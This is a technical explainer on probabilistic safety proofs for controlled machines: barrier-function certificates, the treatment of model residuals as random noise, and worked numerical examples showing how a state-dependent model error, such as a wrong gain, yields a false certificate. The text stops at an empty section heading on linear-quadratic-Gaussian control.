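# Treating unmodeled dynamics and model residuals as random noise in closed-loop safety proofs

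## What a probabilistic safety proof assumes about disturbances

To prove that a controlled machine is safe, engineers analyze a mathematical model of it, but the machine never behaves exactly as the model predicts. They often treat the difference as random noise. They fit a probability distribution to it, add the noise to the model, and prove that the noisy model stays out of danger with at least some probability, such as 95 percent over the next hundred control steps. How well that probability applies to the machine depends on how closely the difference behaves like the noise in the proof. The proof is short and uses fewer properties of the noise than the usual wording suggests.

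### Plant, model and residual

*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) simulates a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, walking along a path 7 meters long and 1 meter wide. The robot has 18 degrees of freedom and 12 actuators, and the simulator computes the motion of its whole body 1,000 times a second. The safety argument uses a model with only three variables: position along the path, position across it, and heading. In that model, the robot moves as the velocity command directs, and its legs, feet and contact with the ground are left out.

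The plant is the real physical system under control (in this study, the full simulation stands in for it). The proof uses a simplified description of the plant, called the nominal model. A controller is a rule that picks an action based on the current state. Plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which each action depends on the state that earlier actions produced. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that safety is a property of the closed loop and can't be defined without a controller. Whether a state is safe depends on what the controller does next and what the plant can still do in response. A car two feet from a wall has not hit it yet, but at 100 miles per hour it can't brake in time.

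The residual is the plant's next state minus the next state predicted by the nominal model. Anyone with a log of states and actions can compute it. *Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation*, a 2026 paper on quadcopter flight, subtracts the predicted velocity from the measured velocity at each step and divides by the step length to get an unexplained acceleration. In simulation, this acceleration came mainly from air drag and injected disturbances. In the flight experiments, it also reflected a deliberate change in mass and inertia.

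Write f for the nominal model with the controller already built in, x(k) for the state at step k, and r(k) for the residual. The plant then obeys

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + r(k),

and the model that the proof certifies is

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + w(k),

where each w(k) comes from one fixed probability distribution. The two lines look alike, but they have a different standing. The first is bookkeeping: it holds for any machine and any model, because r is by definition whatever makes it hold. The second is a claim about the world.

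### From an average to a probability

The usual tool for the proof is a barrier function, which one can think of as a danger score B(x) for every state x. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, who certify models that are themselves trained neural networks, use conditions that in their simplest form read:

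- B(x) is at least 0 everywhere;
- B(x) is at most η in every state where a run may start;
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state;
- from any safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + β.

The last of these four conditions is the drift condition, in which β allows a small amount of growth. If all four hold, the closed-loop model avoids the unsafe states for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βN). A proved lower bound of this kind is called a safety certificate. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) traces the bound to Kushner's work on the stability of random systems.

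The derivation takes a few lines. Freeze the state at the moment it first becomes unsafe, so that it stays there for the rest of the run. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use this device, and it costs nothing, since the frozen run becomes unsafe if and only if the original one does. Until the freeze, the drift condition lets the average of B rise by at most β per step. After it, B does not move. The average starts at η or below, so after N steps

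E[B(x(N))] ≤ η + βN.

Now consider the runs that became unsafe somewhere along the way. Each of them still sits in an unsafe state at step N, with a B of at least 1. B is nowhere negative, so the other runs cannot pull the average down to compensate, and the average is at least as large as the share of runs that went wrong:

P(unsafe within N steps) ≤ E[B(x(N))] ≤ η + βN.

Subtracting from 1 gives the certificate. (The final step is Markov's inequality.) The quadruped paper by Cosner and colleagues gets a closely related bound from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a nonnegative process with a non-rising average ever climbs above a given level. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) reaches the same kind of bound by induction backward from the last step. In every version, the dynamics enter only through the drift condition, which concerns a single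 step. Nobody has to compute where the system will be a hundred steps from now, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

For a numerical case, take a machine with a single state x that is unsafe when |x| is at least 1. Under the nominal model the controller shrinks x by 5 percent per step, so the certified model is x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + w(k). Let w be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, and let runs start with |x| at most 0.2. Choose B(x) = x². This is at least 1 on the unsafe states, it gives η = 0.04, and

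E[(0.95x + w)²] = 0.9025x² + 0.0001 ≤ x² + 0.0001,

so β = 0.0001. Over 100 steps the certificate is 1 − (0.04 + 0.01), or 95 percent.

The figure depends on the choice of B. With B(x) = x⁴, η drops to 0.0016 and β to about 0.0000004, which gives a figure of 99.8 percent for the same model. The model's actual probability of staying safe is higher than either figure. Certificates of this type tend to be loose, and Cosner and colleagues found that their own bound was often quite conservative compared with simulated failure rates. As long as the drift condition holds, a loose certificate underestimates the probability of staying safe.

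If β is 0, the bound does not depend on the horizon N and the certificate covers all future time, which is the form Cao and colleagues use. This is not possible with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe region, because a disturbance large enough to push the system out of the region eventually occurs. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) illustrates this with a system whose controller can cancel everything except a standard Gaussian disturbance. If the safe region is |x| < 1, even the best controller has at least a 30 percent chance of failure at every step.

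### What "independent noise" contains

Papers tend to describe the disturbance w briefly. Mazouz and colleagues model it as stationary Gaussian noise with zero mean and a fixed covariance matrix. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025), whose running example is a warehouse robot on slippery floors, samples it independently at each time step from one distribution. For the quadruped, it is an "i.i.d. random process", meaning independent and identically distributed. Each description makes several claims that can be true or false separately.

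One assumption is that the noise has zero mean, so on average it doesn't push the state in any direction. If w in the numerical case had mean m, the expected next value of x² would be 0.9025x² + 1.9mx + m² + 0.0001, and the slack β would have to cover the extra terms wherever the 5 percent contraction did not. A nonzero mean does no harm if the engineer knows it, because it can be included in f. The quadruped study did something similar. It estimated an average disturbance of −0.0132 along the path and −0.0034 across it from 15 minutes of walking data, and its controller took the estimate into account.

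The proof also assumes that the noise distribution does not depend on the state. It is the same at x = 0.9 as at x = 0, so measurements from the middle of the safe region also apply at the edge. This is why a single variance, 0.0001, could be used for every x in the numerical case.

The proof also assumes that each step's disturbance is independent of the earlier ones. Cosner and colleagues explain in a footnote that this makes the model a Markov process, so the expected next value of B given the entire history equals its expected next value given the present state alone. An engineer can therefore check the drift condition at each state without considering how the system got there.

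Finally, the proof assumes that the engineer knows the distribution and that it still holds when the machine is in operation. Without the variance, the engineer cannot compute β. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) notes that model-based certificates assume the dynamics and the disturbance distribution are fully known. Its own method replaces the known distribution with a compact set of possible disturbances and a finite number of samples, and the guarantee comes with a confidence level because the samples may be unrepresentative. But f must still be exactly right, and the samples and the disturbances in operation must all be independent draws from the same distribution. In this line of work, "unknown distribution" therefore removes only the need to specify the distribution, and the other assumptions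 remain.

### What the bound itself requires

None of those claims appears in the derivation above, which uses nothing about the disturbance beyond the expected next value of B, given what has happened so far. Chen and colleagues write the drift condition with a transition kernel, the probability distribution of the next state given the present one, so the condition contains no noise term. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* conditions its theorem on the whole past, makes no i.i.d. assumption, and notes that the guarantee still holds if the distribution changes within the stated bounds. Assuming independent noise is a convenient way to make the drift condition checkable, but the bound does not require it.

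Noise may depend on the state, provided the proof models that dependence correctly. Santoyo and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the random disturbance by a state-dependent factor σ(x). In the numerical example, suppose the standard deviation of w is 0.3|x| instead of 0.01, still with mean zero and a fresh draw at each step. The expected next value of x² is then 0.9025x² + 0.09x² = 0.9925x², which is below x². The slack β is therefore 0, and the machine gets a 96 percent safety certificate over any horizon, even though the noise near the edge of the safe region is thirty times as large as before.

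Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, give a more physical example, in which a certificate for reaching a target relies on the same kind of drift condition. A robot starts at distance 10 from its target and at each step either advances by 0.01 or slips back by 0.01. On level ground it slips a quarter of the time, so it gains 0.005 per step on average. Between distances 7 and 3 there is a slope, which at its steepest point, distance 5, raises the slip probability by a, to 1/4 + a. Each slip is a fresh random event, but its probability depends on the robot's position. At the steepest point, the distance changes by −0.005 + 0.02a per step on average. If a is 0.1, the robot still gains 0.003 per step there, and a proof that includes the slope can use that smaller figure. A proof that the average gain is 0.005 everywhere is correct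 only if a = 0.

The same reasoning gives an exact test for the one-dimensional machine. Let m be the conditional mean of the residual, that is, its average given the present state and, where needed, the past, and let s be the average of its square under the same conditions. With B(x) = x², the plant itself satisfies the drift condition if and only if

1.9xm + s ≤ 0.0975x² + β

for every safe state x and every history that can lead to it. A residual that passes with β = 0.0001 inherits the 95 percent certificate, whether it is random or not. A fully deterministic residual can pass, for instance one that always nudges x gently toward zero. The left-hand side also shows which statistics matter. An average of r over a whole data set, or a histogram of it, does not determine m, because m is an average taken separately for each state and history.

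### Randomness and ignorance

The uncertainty behind a residual can be aleatoric, meaning randomness that recurs in every run, or epistemic, meaning ignorance of something fixed. Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with a damped pendulum in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*. Air currents and vibrations of the pivot disturb the pendulum randomly at every instant, so two releases from the same position follow different paths, and no amount of data will remove the scatter. The damping coefficient is fixed, so more data will narrow down its value. Their epistemic category also includes errors in the form of the model, such as a wrong formula or a missing state variable, which more data cannot correct as long as the model keeps that form.

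Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric (random) or epistemic (due to limited knowledge) depends partly on how the problem is set up. If a person releases a pendulum by hand, the starting angle of one release is a fixed number that a better sensor could pin down. Over many releases the starting angle varies, and it is reasonable to treat it as random. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022), a paper on synthesizing controllers with formal guarantees, uses the usual classification for safety proofs, in which noise is aleatoric and imprecise knowledge of the model's parameters is epistemic. The paper adds that the models behind several existing synthesis methods capture only the aleatoric part.

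In the certified model, w is aleatoric by construction because it is drawn anew at every step. The residual r can be aleatoric, epistemic, or a mixture. For the quadruped, part of the residual was Gaussian disturbances that the researchers injected into the robot's position and velocity to imitate uncertain terrain. The rest was the mismatch between an 18-degree-of-freedom body and a model that describes it with three numbers. With the injected noise switched off, a deterministic simulator would reproduce that mismatch identically from the same full state and commands. Cosner and colleagues modeled both parts together as a single i.i.d. process.

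## How model error is turned into a noise term

To check the drift condition, an engineer needs the average effect of the disturbance at every state, but a log of the running machine yields only a list of residuals. To get the noise term w, the engineer usually fits a nominal model, computes its one-step residuals on the logged data, estimates their mean and covariance, assumes they are draws from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and certifies the model with the Gaussian added. This procedure discards much of the log's information about the model error.

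### From log to certificate

In the numerical case above, the controller was supposed to shrink x by 5 percent per step. Suppose a wrong gain makes x grow by 2 percent per step instead. The residual is then 1.02x − 0.95x = 0.07x, a deterministic function of x. We call this the gain-error example.

The engineer took the 0.95 from a design calculation and doesn't know that it is wrong. To find the noise level, the engineer records many runs of 20 steps each, with starting points spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2. Positive and negative residuals cancel, so their mean is zero, and their standard deviation is 0.0099. This rounds to 0.01, the noise level for which the proof gave 95 percent over 100 steps. But when started at 0.2, the plant becomes unsafe at step 82 every time.

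Using only one-step residuals leaves out some of the evidence of model error. Each prediction restarts from the latest measured state, so errors never add up, and the largest residual in the log is about 0.02. If the engineer ran the model for 20 steps from 0.2 without new measurements, it would predict 0.07, while the plant would be at 0.30.

Taking the mean and covariance then discards the order of the residuals and the states where they occurred. Shuffling the log changes neither statistic. In the original order, the residuals of a single run all have the same sign, and each is 2 percent larger than the one before. They lie on a straight line when plotted against the state.

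The zero mean is weaker evidence than it looks. When an engineer fits a model with a constant term by least squares, the residuals on the fitted data average exactly zero whatever the plant is like. Otherwise, changing the constant would reduce the squared error further.

Treating the residual as Gaussian noise assumes that its value at each step is drawn independently of the last, from the same distribution everywhere. The two numbers don't justify these assumptions. Willems (2004) complained that in time-series analysis it is often unclear what a stochastic model "claims about reality". Here the model implies that a push away from zero is as likely as a push toward it, but the actual residual always points away from zero.

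The certificate also doesn't record which controller produced the data. The log covers only the states reached with that controller, those starting points and that run length, which in the example means |x| below 0.3. The proof uses the same value, 0.01, out to |x| = 1, where the residual is 0.07.

### Networks, Gaussian processes and Kalman filters

If the nominal model is a neural network, the covariance usually comes from maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the logged data most probable. For n residuals and Gaussian noise with covariance R, the logarithm of that probability is, up to a constant,

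−(n/2) log det R − ½ Σ r(k)ᵀR⁻¹r(k),

and its maximum lies at R = (1/n) Σ r(k)r(k)ᵀ, the average squared residual. Whatever the network failed to learn goes into R along with the real noise, and the sum doesn't distinguish between them.

A Gaussian process, a statistical method for learning an unknown function, retains more of the information in the log. Here the unknown function is the residual. For each state x, the Gaussian process returns a predicted residual μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The engineer adds μ(x) to the nominal model and uses σ²(x) as the noise variance. In the gain-error example, μ(x) would be close to 0.07x over the range of states in the log, and the corrected model would be unstable, as the machine is.

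The variance is harder to interpret as noise. Its formula is

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x,X)[K + s²I]⁻¹k(X,x).

Here k is a chosen measure of similarity between two states, X is the set of logged states, K holds their similarities to one another, and s² is the assumed measurement noise. The first term is the uncertainty before any data are used, and the second is the amount the data remove. The formula does not include the measured residuals, although engineers often use them to tune k and s², so σ²(x) mainly reflects how far x lies from the logged states. It describes uncertainty about a fixed function, but a proof that uses it as noise assumes that the error is drawn again at every step.

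Kalman filtering also treats model error as noise. A Kalman filter estimates a machine's state by predicting it with a model and then correcting the prediction toward the latest measurement. The size of the correction depends on the process noise covariance, which the engineer assigns to the model's errors. If this covariance is too small, the filter relies too heavily on a wrong model and gives the measurements little weight, so engineers raise it above the level of any physical noise.

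Raising the process noise works well in the gain-error example because it makes the filter close a larger fraction of the gap between prediction and measurement. Suppose the sensor is exact and the fraction is fixed. If the filter closes 10 percent of the gap, the estimate settles 38 percent below the true x. At 50 percent it settles 6 percent below, and at 90 percent less than 1 percent below.

A safety proof covers the next 100 steps without any measurements to correct the model. Raising the standard deviation of w from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the certified probability of staying safe, using B(x) = x², from 95 to 71 percent, but the plant is certain to fail when it starts from 0.2. The certificate overstates the plant's safety until the standard deviation reaches about 0.098, where the bound falls to zero.

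Forecasters who combine models with observations often treat the constant part of the error separately. *Inference of stochastic parameterizations for model error treatment* (2018) describes the usual division, in which systematic error is the mean over a long time window and random error is the departure from that mean. The conventional method estimates the systematic error, or bias, by adding it to the state as an extra variable. A filter that leaves out the random part usually underestimates its forecast covariance. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes the more general technique of state augmentation, in which the modeler also prescribes how the bias variables change over time.

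### Certifying a neural network

Mazouz and colleagues certify the sum of a network f, which represents the machine and its controller together, and stationary Gaussian noise with covariance R. They trained ten such networks: four of a pendulum, two of a cart balancing a pole, three of a wheeled Husky robot keeping to a lane, and one of a two-link pendulum called the acrobot.

Their algorithm divides the safe set into regions and encloses the network between two linear functions in each. An optimizer then searches for a polynomial barrier function of degree 4 that passes the drift condition in every region. If the resulting probability is below 95 percent, the algorithm adds a correcting control input in the regions that need one. With the finest division into regions, the linear enclosures gave these certified probabilities:

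| Network | Hidden layers × neurons | Without added control | With added control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 × 64 | 0.995 | not needed |
| Pendulum | 2 × 64 | 0.919 | 0.999 |
| Pendulum | 3 × 64 | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Pendulum | 5 × 64 | 0.492 | 0.951 |
| Cart and pole | 1 × 128 | 0.599 | 0.985 |
| Cart and pole | 2 × 128 | 0.331 | 0.997 |
| Husky, 4 variables | 1 × 256 | 0.539 | 0.953 |
| Husky, 4 variables | 2 × 256 | 0.384 | 0.951 |
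| Husky, 5 variables | 1 × 512 | 0.000 | 0.951 |
| Acrobot | 1 × 512 | 0.088 | 0.951 |

The low figures partly reflect loose bounds. For the cart and pole with a one-layer network, increasing the number of regions from 960 to 3,840 raised the certified probability from 0.375 to 0.599 with no change to the network.

The paper does not state the horizon or the noise covariance for these results, but the figures without added control are consistent with a horizon of one step. For the two-layer pendulum, β is 0.079 and the probability is 0.919, which leaves 0.002 for η if N is 1. Over 13 steps, the same β would reduce the bound to zero. Added control cuts β to 0.000001, so the horizon hardly affects those figures.

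No theorem in the paper links the probabilities to a physical plant, or even to the simulators that supplied the training data. The algorithm takes the covariance R as an input. The paper's equations for the simulated pendulum contain no random term, so under a deterministic controller the network's error is a fixed function of angle and angular velocity.

The Husky networks are further removed from a real robot. The researchers trained a dynamics network and a controller network with a physics simulator, generated new data from those two networks, and trained the certified network on that data. For the acrobot, they report a validation loss of 0.001, an average over data that does not bound the error at any particular state.

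### Deriving a Gaussian residual for a truck

*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) derives the Gaussian residual from assumptions about sensors. The paper simulates a six-wheeled, 45-tonne mining truck whose controller must keep the sideslip angle (the angle between the direction the truck points and the direction it moves) below 8.6 degrees. Because road friction varies and is hard to estimate while driving, the paper uses a simplified vehicle model and lets the variance of the measured response cover the model's errors.

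The derivation starts with sensor noise, which is assumed to be Gaussian because it sums many small thermal fluctuations. The controller predicts the next response from a noisy measurement, then compares the prediction with the next noisy measurement. A lemma shows that the difference has mean zero and covariance MΣMᵀ + Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the sensor noise and the matrix M describes how an error in the present response carries over to the next one.

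The lemma assumes that the structure of the nominal model is correct "up to parameter uncertainty". Its proof also assumes that the real truck follows the same function f as the prediction, so the two copies of f cancel to first order and leave only sensor noise. If the truck followed a different function g, or the same formula with different tire stiffnesses, a term proportional to g − f would remain and shift the mean. Yet Liao and Yang also describe the residual as reflecting unmodeled changes in road friction, which are this kind of error.

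While the truck drives, the controller updates Σ from the squares of recent residuals. A steady bias therefore increases the variance and widens the safety margin, but the mean stays at zero. The controller requires the average of the worst 5 percent of predicted outcomes to satisfy its barrier condition, which under the Gaussian model limits the chance of a violation to about 2 percent per step. The bound grows as it is summed over successive steps, and it becomes uninformative after about 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds of driving. Liao and Yang acknowledge this growth and rely on simulations for longer periods.

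### Statistical models of undermodeling

Researchers in system identification, the field that builds dynamic models from measured data, were already modeling these errors statistically in the early 1990s. Goodwin, Gevers and Ninness (1992), in *Quantifying the Error in Estimated Transfer Functions*, split a fitted model's error into variance error and bias error. Variance error comes from noise in the data and typically shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of data points. Bias error arises because the model is too simple to match the true system at any parameter value, which they call undermodeling.

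Stochastic embedding gives the bias error a probability distribution as well. The true system is modeled as the nominal model plus an unknown linear system, whose response k steps after a unit pulse is Gaussian with mean zero and variance αλᵏ. The modeler therefore expects that response to fade. Earlier versions of the method required the modeler to specify α and λ in advance. Goodwin and colleagues claimed that maximum likelihood could estimate them from the residuals, leaving the modeler to choose only the form of the distribution.

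They know that the undermodeling is not random. The distribution describes a population of possible systems, and any given machine is one member of it: "for any given system we will have just one realization". In the gain-error example, an embedding would draw one gain error and keep it for all 100 steps, whereas the noise in a safety proof is redrawn at each step.

In simulations, their error bounds tracked the model's true error well, even when the plant had a two-second delay that the model lacked. The size of the undermodeling was harder to estimate. Over 800 simulated systems with a true α of 1.0, the estimates averaged 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.83, even though each estimate used 1,000 samples. Their analysis also requires noise that is independent of the input, which rules out data recorded under feedback control. Hakvoort and Van den Hof (1997) pointed out more generally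 that the probabilities given by such methods are correct only if the prior assumptions are.

In *Stochastic Embedding revisited*, Ljung, Goodwin and Aguero (2014) reinterpret stochastic embedding in light of newer Bayesian and kernel methods, which include Gaussian processes.

In model error modeling, which the control theorist Lennart Ljung developed, an engineer fits a simple model for control design and a second, more flexible model that predicts the first model's residuals from past inputs. The engineer then treats as noise only the part of the residuals that the second model can't predict. In the gain-error log, the state serves as the input, and regressing the residual on it gives a slope of 0.07 with no remainder.

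*Model Error Modeling and Stochastic Embedding* (Ljung, Goodwin and colleagues, 2015) describes both methods as pairing a simple design model with a complex error model that can vary over time. *Comparing different approaches to model error modeling in robust identification* (2002) compares them with set membership identification, which works with bounds on the error, and notes that all three explicitly treat the model as biased.

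### The case for using noise

Worst-case analysis replaces the noise distribution with a hard limit and proves safety for every sequence of disturbances within it. It can reject machines that are safe in practice. For example, suppose a plant really follows 0.95x plus an independent random disturbance at each step, uniformly distributed between −0.06 and 0.06. A worst-case proof fails because a constant disturbance of 0.06 carries x from 0.2 past 1 in 32 steps. Random disturbances would have to stay near their maximum, on the same side, for more than 30 consecutive steps to have this effect. The barrier B(x) = x², with β = 0.0012, certifies at least an 84 percent probability of staying safe over 100 steps, and the true probability is far higher.

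The advantage comes from drawing a new error at each step. A model error fixed at 0.06 pushes in the same direction for 32 steps, and in that case the worst-case proof should fail.

Goodwin and colleagues also object that hard limits produce bounds that are too wide, because a limit has to cover the rare outlier and the analysis then allows that outlier at every instant. They argue that undermodeling usually comes from physics too complicated to describe exactly, so at best one can capture its average behavior. They add that engineers already accept measurement noise, which is also a probabilistic description of an essentially deterministic process.

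The truck simulations give some support to the claim that worst-case methods are too conservative. In a double lane change on a road with patchy friction, a worst-case controller let the sideslip angle reach 18.2 degrees and had a root-mean-square path error of 19.4 meters. Liao and Yang's controller kept these to 1.1 degrees and 1.1 meters. Liao and Yang attribute the difference to worst-case margins that left too few permitted actions. On a slippery winding course, both controllers stayed within the sideslip limit, and the worst-case one followed the path more closely, with an error of 0.93 meters compared with 1.21. Without online learning of the covariance, the path error of Liao and Yang's controller rose from 1.21 to 86.80 meters.

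Some disturbances, such as the nearly Gaussian thermal noise in a gyroscope, also have no natural bound. An engineer can set a bound so high that the noise almost never exceeds it, but the proof must then cover disturbances of that size at every step.

Finally, Gaussian noise makes the drift condition easy to compute. If the model predicts y for the next state and v is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², then

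E[(y + v)⁴] = y⁴ + 6σ²y² + 3σ⁴.

The average of a polynomial barrier function is also a polynomial in y, with known coefficients. Mazouz and colleagues use this to turn the search for a barrier function into a problem that standard solvers can handle. An unknown function of the state has no such constants, so a proof that accounts for it needs its value, or a bound on it, at every x.

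## Model error that depends on the state

The log in the gain-error example came from runs that started near zero, so it contained no state beyond 0.3. Collecting new data from the whole safe region lowers the certificate from the false 95 percent, but the new certificate is also false because the proof still treats a fixed function of the state as a random draw.

### A wrong gain with good data

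Suppose the engineer places the machine at many starting points spread evenly between −1 and 1 and records a single step from each. Each residual equals 0.07x, so the residuals are spread evenly between −0.07 and 0.07, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.07/√3, or about 0.040. Recording more steps would only confirm this mean and standard deviation.

With B(x) = x² and runs that start with |x| at most 0.2, η is 0.04 as before, and β is the variance of the noise, 0.00163. Over 100 steps the certificate is

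1 − (0.04 + 0.163) = 0.797.

This model also allows a much tighter bound on the failure probability. Because the model is linear and its noise is Gaussian, the state stays Gaussian. Its mean decays from 0.2 toward zero, and its standard deviation rises toward 0.129. The edge of the safe region is always at least 7.5 standard deviations from the mean. Summing over all 100 steps gives a failure probability below 10⁻¹¹.

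The plant multiplies x by 1.02 at each step, so it still fails at step 82 every time it starts from 0.2. The loose bound allowed a 20 percent chance of failure, which was closer to the true probability than the result of the precise calculation.

The proof fails because the plant does not always satisfy the drift condition. In one step, B rises from x² to 1.0404x², an increase of 0.0404x², but β allows an increase of only 0.00163. The condition therefore holds only while |x| is below about 0.201. A run that starts at x = 0.2 satisfies the condition on the first step, which moves the state to 0.204, and violates it on every later step. Near the edge of the safe region, the increase is 25 times what β allows.

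In the exact test from the first section, 1.9xm + s ≤ 0.0975x² + β, the noise assumption causes error mainly by setting the conditional mean m to zero. The true m is 0.07x, and the true mean square s is 0.0049x². The noise model also replaces s with its average over the data, but this does little harm, since even at the edge s is only 0.0049, against an allowance of 0.0975. Setting m to zero removes the term 1.9xm, which equals 0.133x² and exceeds the allowance of 0.0975x² on its own.

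The engineer could restore the drift condition by raising β to 0.0404, the largest increase anywhere in the safe region. The certificate would then be true, but it would reach zero after 24 steps, long before the plant fails.

None of the residuals in the failing run looks alarming. The first is 0.014, about a third of the assumed standard deviation, and the last one before the failure is 0.07, or 1.7 standard deviations. A Gaussian variable falls at least that far from its mean about 8 percent of the time.

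### What the probability could refer to

If the plant and its controller are deterministic, every run from a given start follows the same path, so either all of them fail or none do. In the gain-error example, the plant fails within 100 steps if and only if |x| starts at 0.138 or more.

The 79.7 percent figure is too high even as a probability over starting points. If starts are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, 69 percent of them stay safe for 100 steps, and only about 10 percent stay safe for 200. The certificate also covers each start separately, so good results from starts near zero can't make up for certain failure from 0.2.

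The probability could also refer to a population of machines. Suppose each machine has a fixed gain error, and these errors are spread evenly between −0.07 and 0.07. Then 2.7 percent of the machines fail within 100 steps when starting from 0.2, and those machines fail on every run from 0.2. A manufacturer could use that percentage, but the noise model computes a different quantity.

The certified figure also barely changes when a small increase in gain error makes the plant unsafe within the horizon. The plant reaches the edge at step 102 with a gain error of 0.066, and at step 96 with 0.067. Over a horizon of 100 steps, the true probability of staying safe drops from 1 to 0 between these two values. If the engineer refits the noise for each value, the certified figure drops from 81.5 to 81.0 percent.

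### Zero on average and zero at each state

The data-set average of the residual is the average of m(x) over the logged states. As in the earlier log, positive and negative values cancel, and they would do so for any residual with r(−x) = −r(x), however large it is. A constant offset would show up in the average. The cancellation does not reduce the error acting on the plant, because at each step the plant is in a single state x and is subject to the m(x) for that state.

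Four plants with the same nominal model, 0.95x, show how little the histogram reveals. Under the engineer's sampling scheme, each of them produces residuals spread evenly between −0.07 and 0.07:

| Residual at state x | Plant's next state | Conditional mean | Runs of 100 steps from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.07x | 0.88x | −0.07x | never fail |
| 0.07x or −0.07x, by coin toss | 1.02x or 0.88x | 0 | fail with probability at most 4 percent |
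| Independent draw between −0.07 and 0.07 | 0.95x plus the draw | 0 | fail with probability below 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.07x | 1.02x | 0.07x | always fail, at step 82 |

Any method that uses only the histogram of residuals gives all four plants the same certificate, even if it fits the distribution exactly instead of assuming a Gaussian. Plotting the residual against the state distinguishes the plants, because the four plots show a falling line, an X, an even band and a rising line.

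At every state, the coin-toss plant's residual is the same size as the gain-error plant's, but its sign is random. The expected next value of x² is the average of 1.0404x² and 0.7744x², which is 0.9074x², so the plant gets the same 96 percent certificate as the state-dependent noise in the first section.

### Why feedback matters

Running the nominal model forward with noise gives

x(k) = 0.95ᵏx(0) + w(k−1) + 0.95w(k−2) + … + 0.95ᵏ⁻¹w(0).

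Each disturbance enters once and then fades by 5 percent per step. The factor 0.95 is the loop's pole. A linear loop with several variables has several poles, the eigenvalues of its matrix, and it is stable if all of them are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Noise that is independent of the state does not change the poles, however strong it is. Here the standard deviation of x is at most 3.2 times that of the noise, so stronger noise widens the spread of x but cannot make it grow without bound.

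A residual of 0.07x does not fade, because the plant produces a new one from each new state. It adds to the factor itself: 0.95x + 0.07x = 1.02x. The pole has moved from 0.95 to 1.02, and the loop has become unstable. (A random disturbance can also destabilize the loop if its size scales with the state. The average of x² grows once the standard deviation exceeds 0.31|x|.)

The same argument applies to control systems in general. Let u be the controller's command, G the model of how the plant responds to it, E the error in that model, and d a true outside disturbance. The plant's output is then

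y = Gu + Eu + d.

Treating model error as noise replaces Eu + d with a single random signal that does not depend on the command u. This would not affect stability if an operator had written out the commands in advance, because Eu would then be fixed too. But a feedback controller computes u from the output y, so the error Eu changes y, which changes u, which in turn changes the error.

### The small-gain test

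The small-gain theorem gives a condition under which this circulation dies out. It treats the closed loop as two parts, each of which takes the other's output as its input. The nominal loop maps residuals to states, and the model error maps states to residuals. The gain of each part is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. If the product of the two gains is below 1, the closed loop is stable.

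In the gain-error example, a push of constant size 1 accumulates in the nominal loop to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/0.05 = 20. Write X for the largest |x| in a run and R for the largest |r|. Then X is at most |x(0)| + 20R. If the model error never exceeds g|x|, R is at most gX, and substituting gives

X ≤ |x(0)| / (1 − 20g), provided that 20g < 1.

For the actual error g is 0.07, and the product is 0.07/0.05 = 1.4. The test fails, as it should.

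The test uses only the bound g, so its conclusion holds even if the residual is nonlinear in x, changes over time or switches sign. Because the test ignores the residual's sign, the plant with residual −0.07x also scores 1.4, although it is safer than the model. *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) describes how the small-gain methods of the 1960s gave a sufficient condition for stability, and how control theorists later showed that the same condition is also necessary if stability must hold for every error in a particular set. An engineer who knows only that |r| is at most 0.07|x| has to allow for r = 0.07x.

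The nominal loop amplifies slow signals more than fast ones, with a gain of 20 for a constant push but only 0.51 for a push that reverses at every step. It would therefore tolerate a model error with a gain of almost 2 if the error responded only to such rapid reversals. This matters because nominal models are commonly accurate at low frequencies and get worse at high ones (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*). *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979) gives a matrix version of the test for plants with several inputs and outputs. Let G be the nominal loop and (I + L)G the true one. Under mild conditions, the true closed loop is stable if, at every frequency, the smallest factor by which I + G⁻¹ stretches any vector exceeds the largest factor by which L does.

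White noise contains all frequencies equally, so its effect depends on the loop's root-mean-square gain over all frequencies, which is 3.2 in the example. Multiplying 0.07 by 3.2 gives 0.22, which looks safe. A residual that depends on the state can stay at the loop's weakest frequency, where the gain is 20. Doyle remarks that always designing for the worst frequency would seem misguided for noise alone. Control theorists accepted this approach because it let them treat noise and model error together. By 1996, Fernando Paganini's thesis had offered a way to treat the two separately by describing white noise as a set of signals that pass statistical tests.

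The test still needs a value of g that holds over the whole operating range. In *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, Lehtomaki (1981) separates the mathematical question of how much error a control system tolerates from whether the real errors are that small. The second question depends on the physics of the plant and the assumptions behind the model. Lehtomaki complains that models rarely come with a statement of the inputs for which they are accurate.

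### Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control

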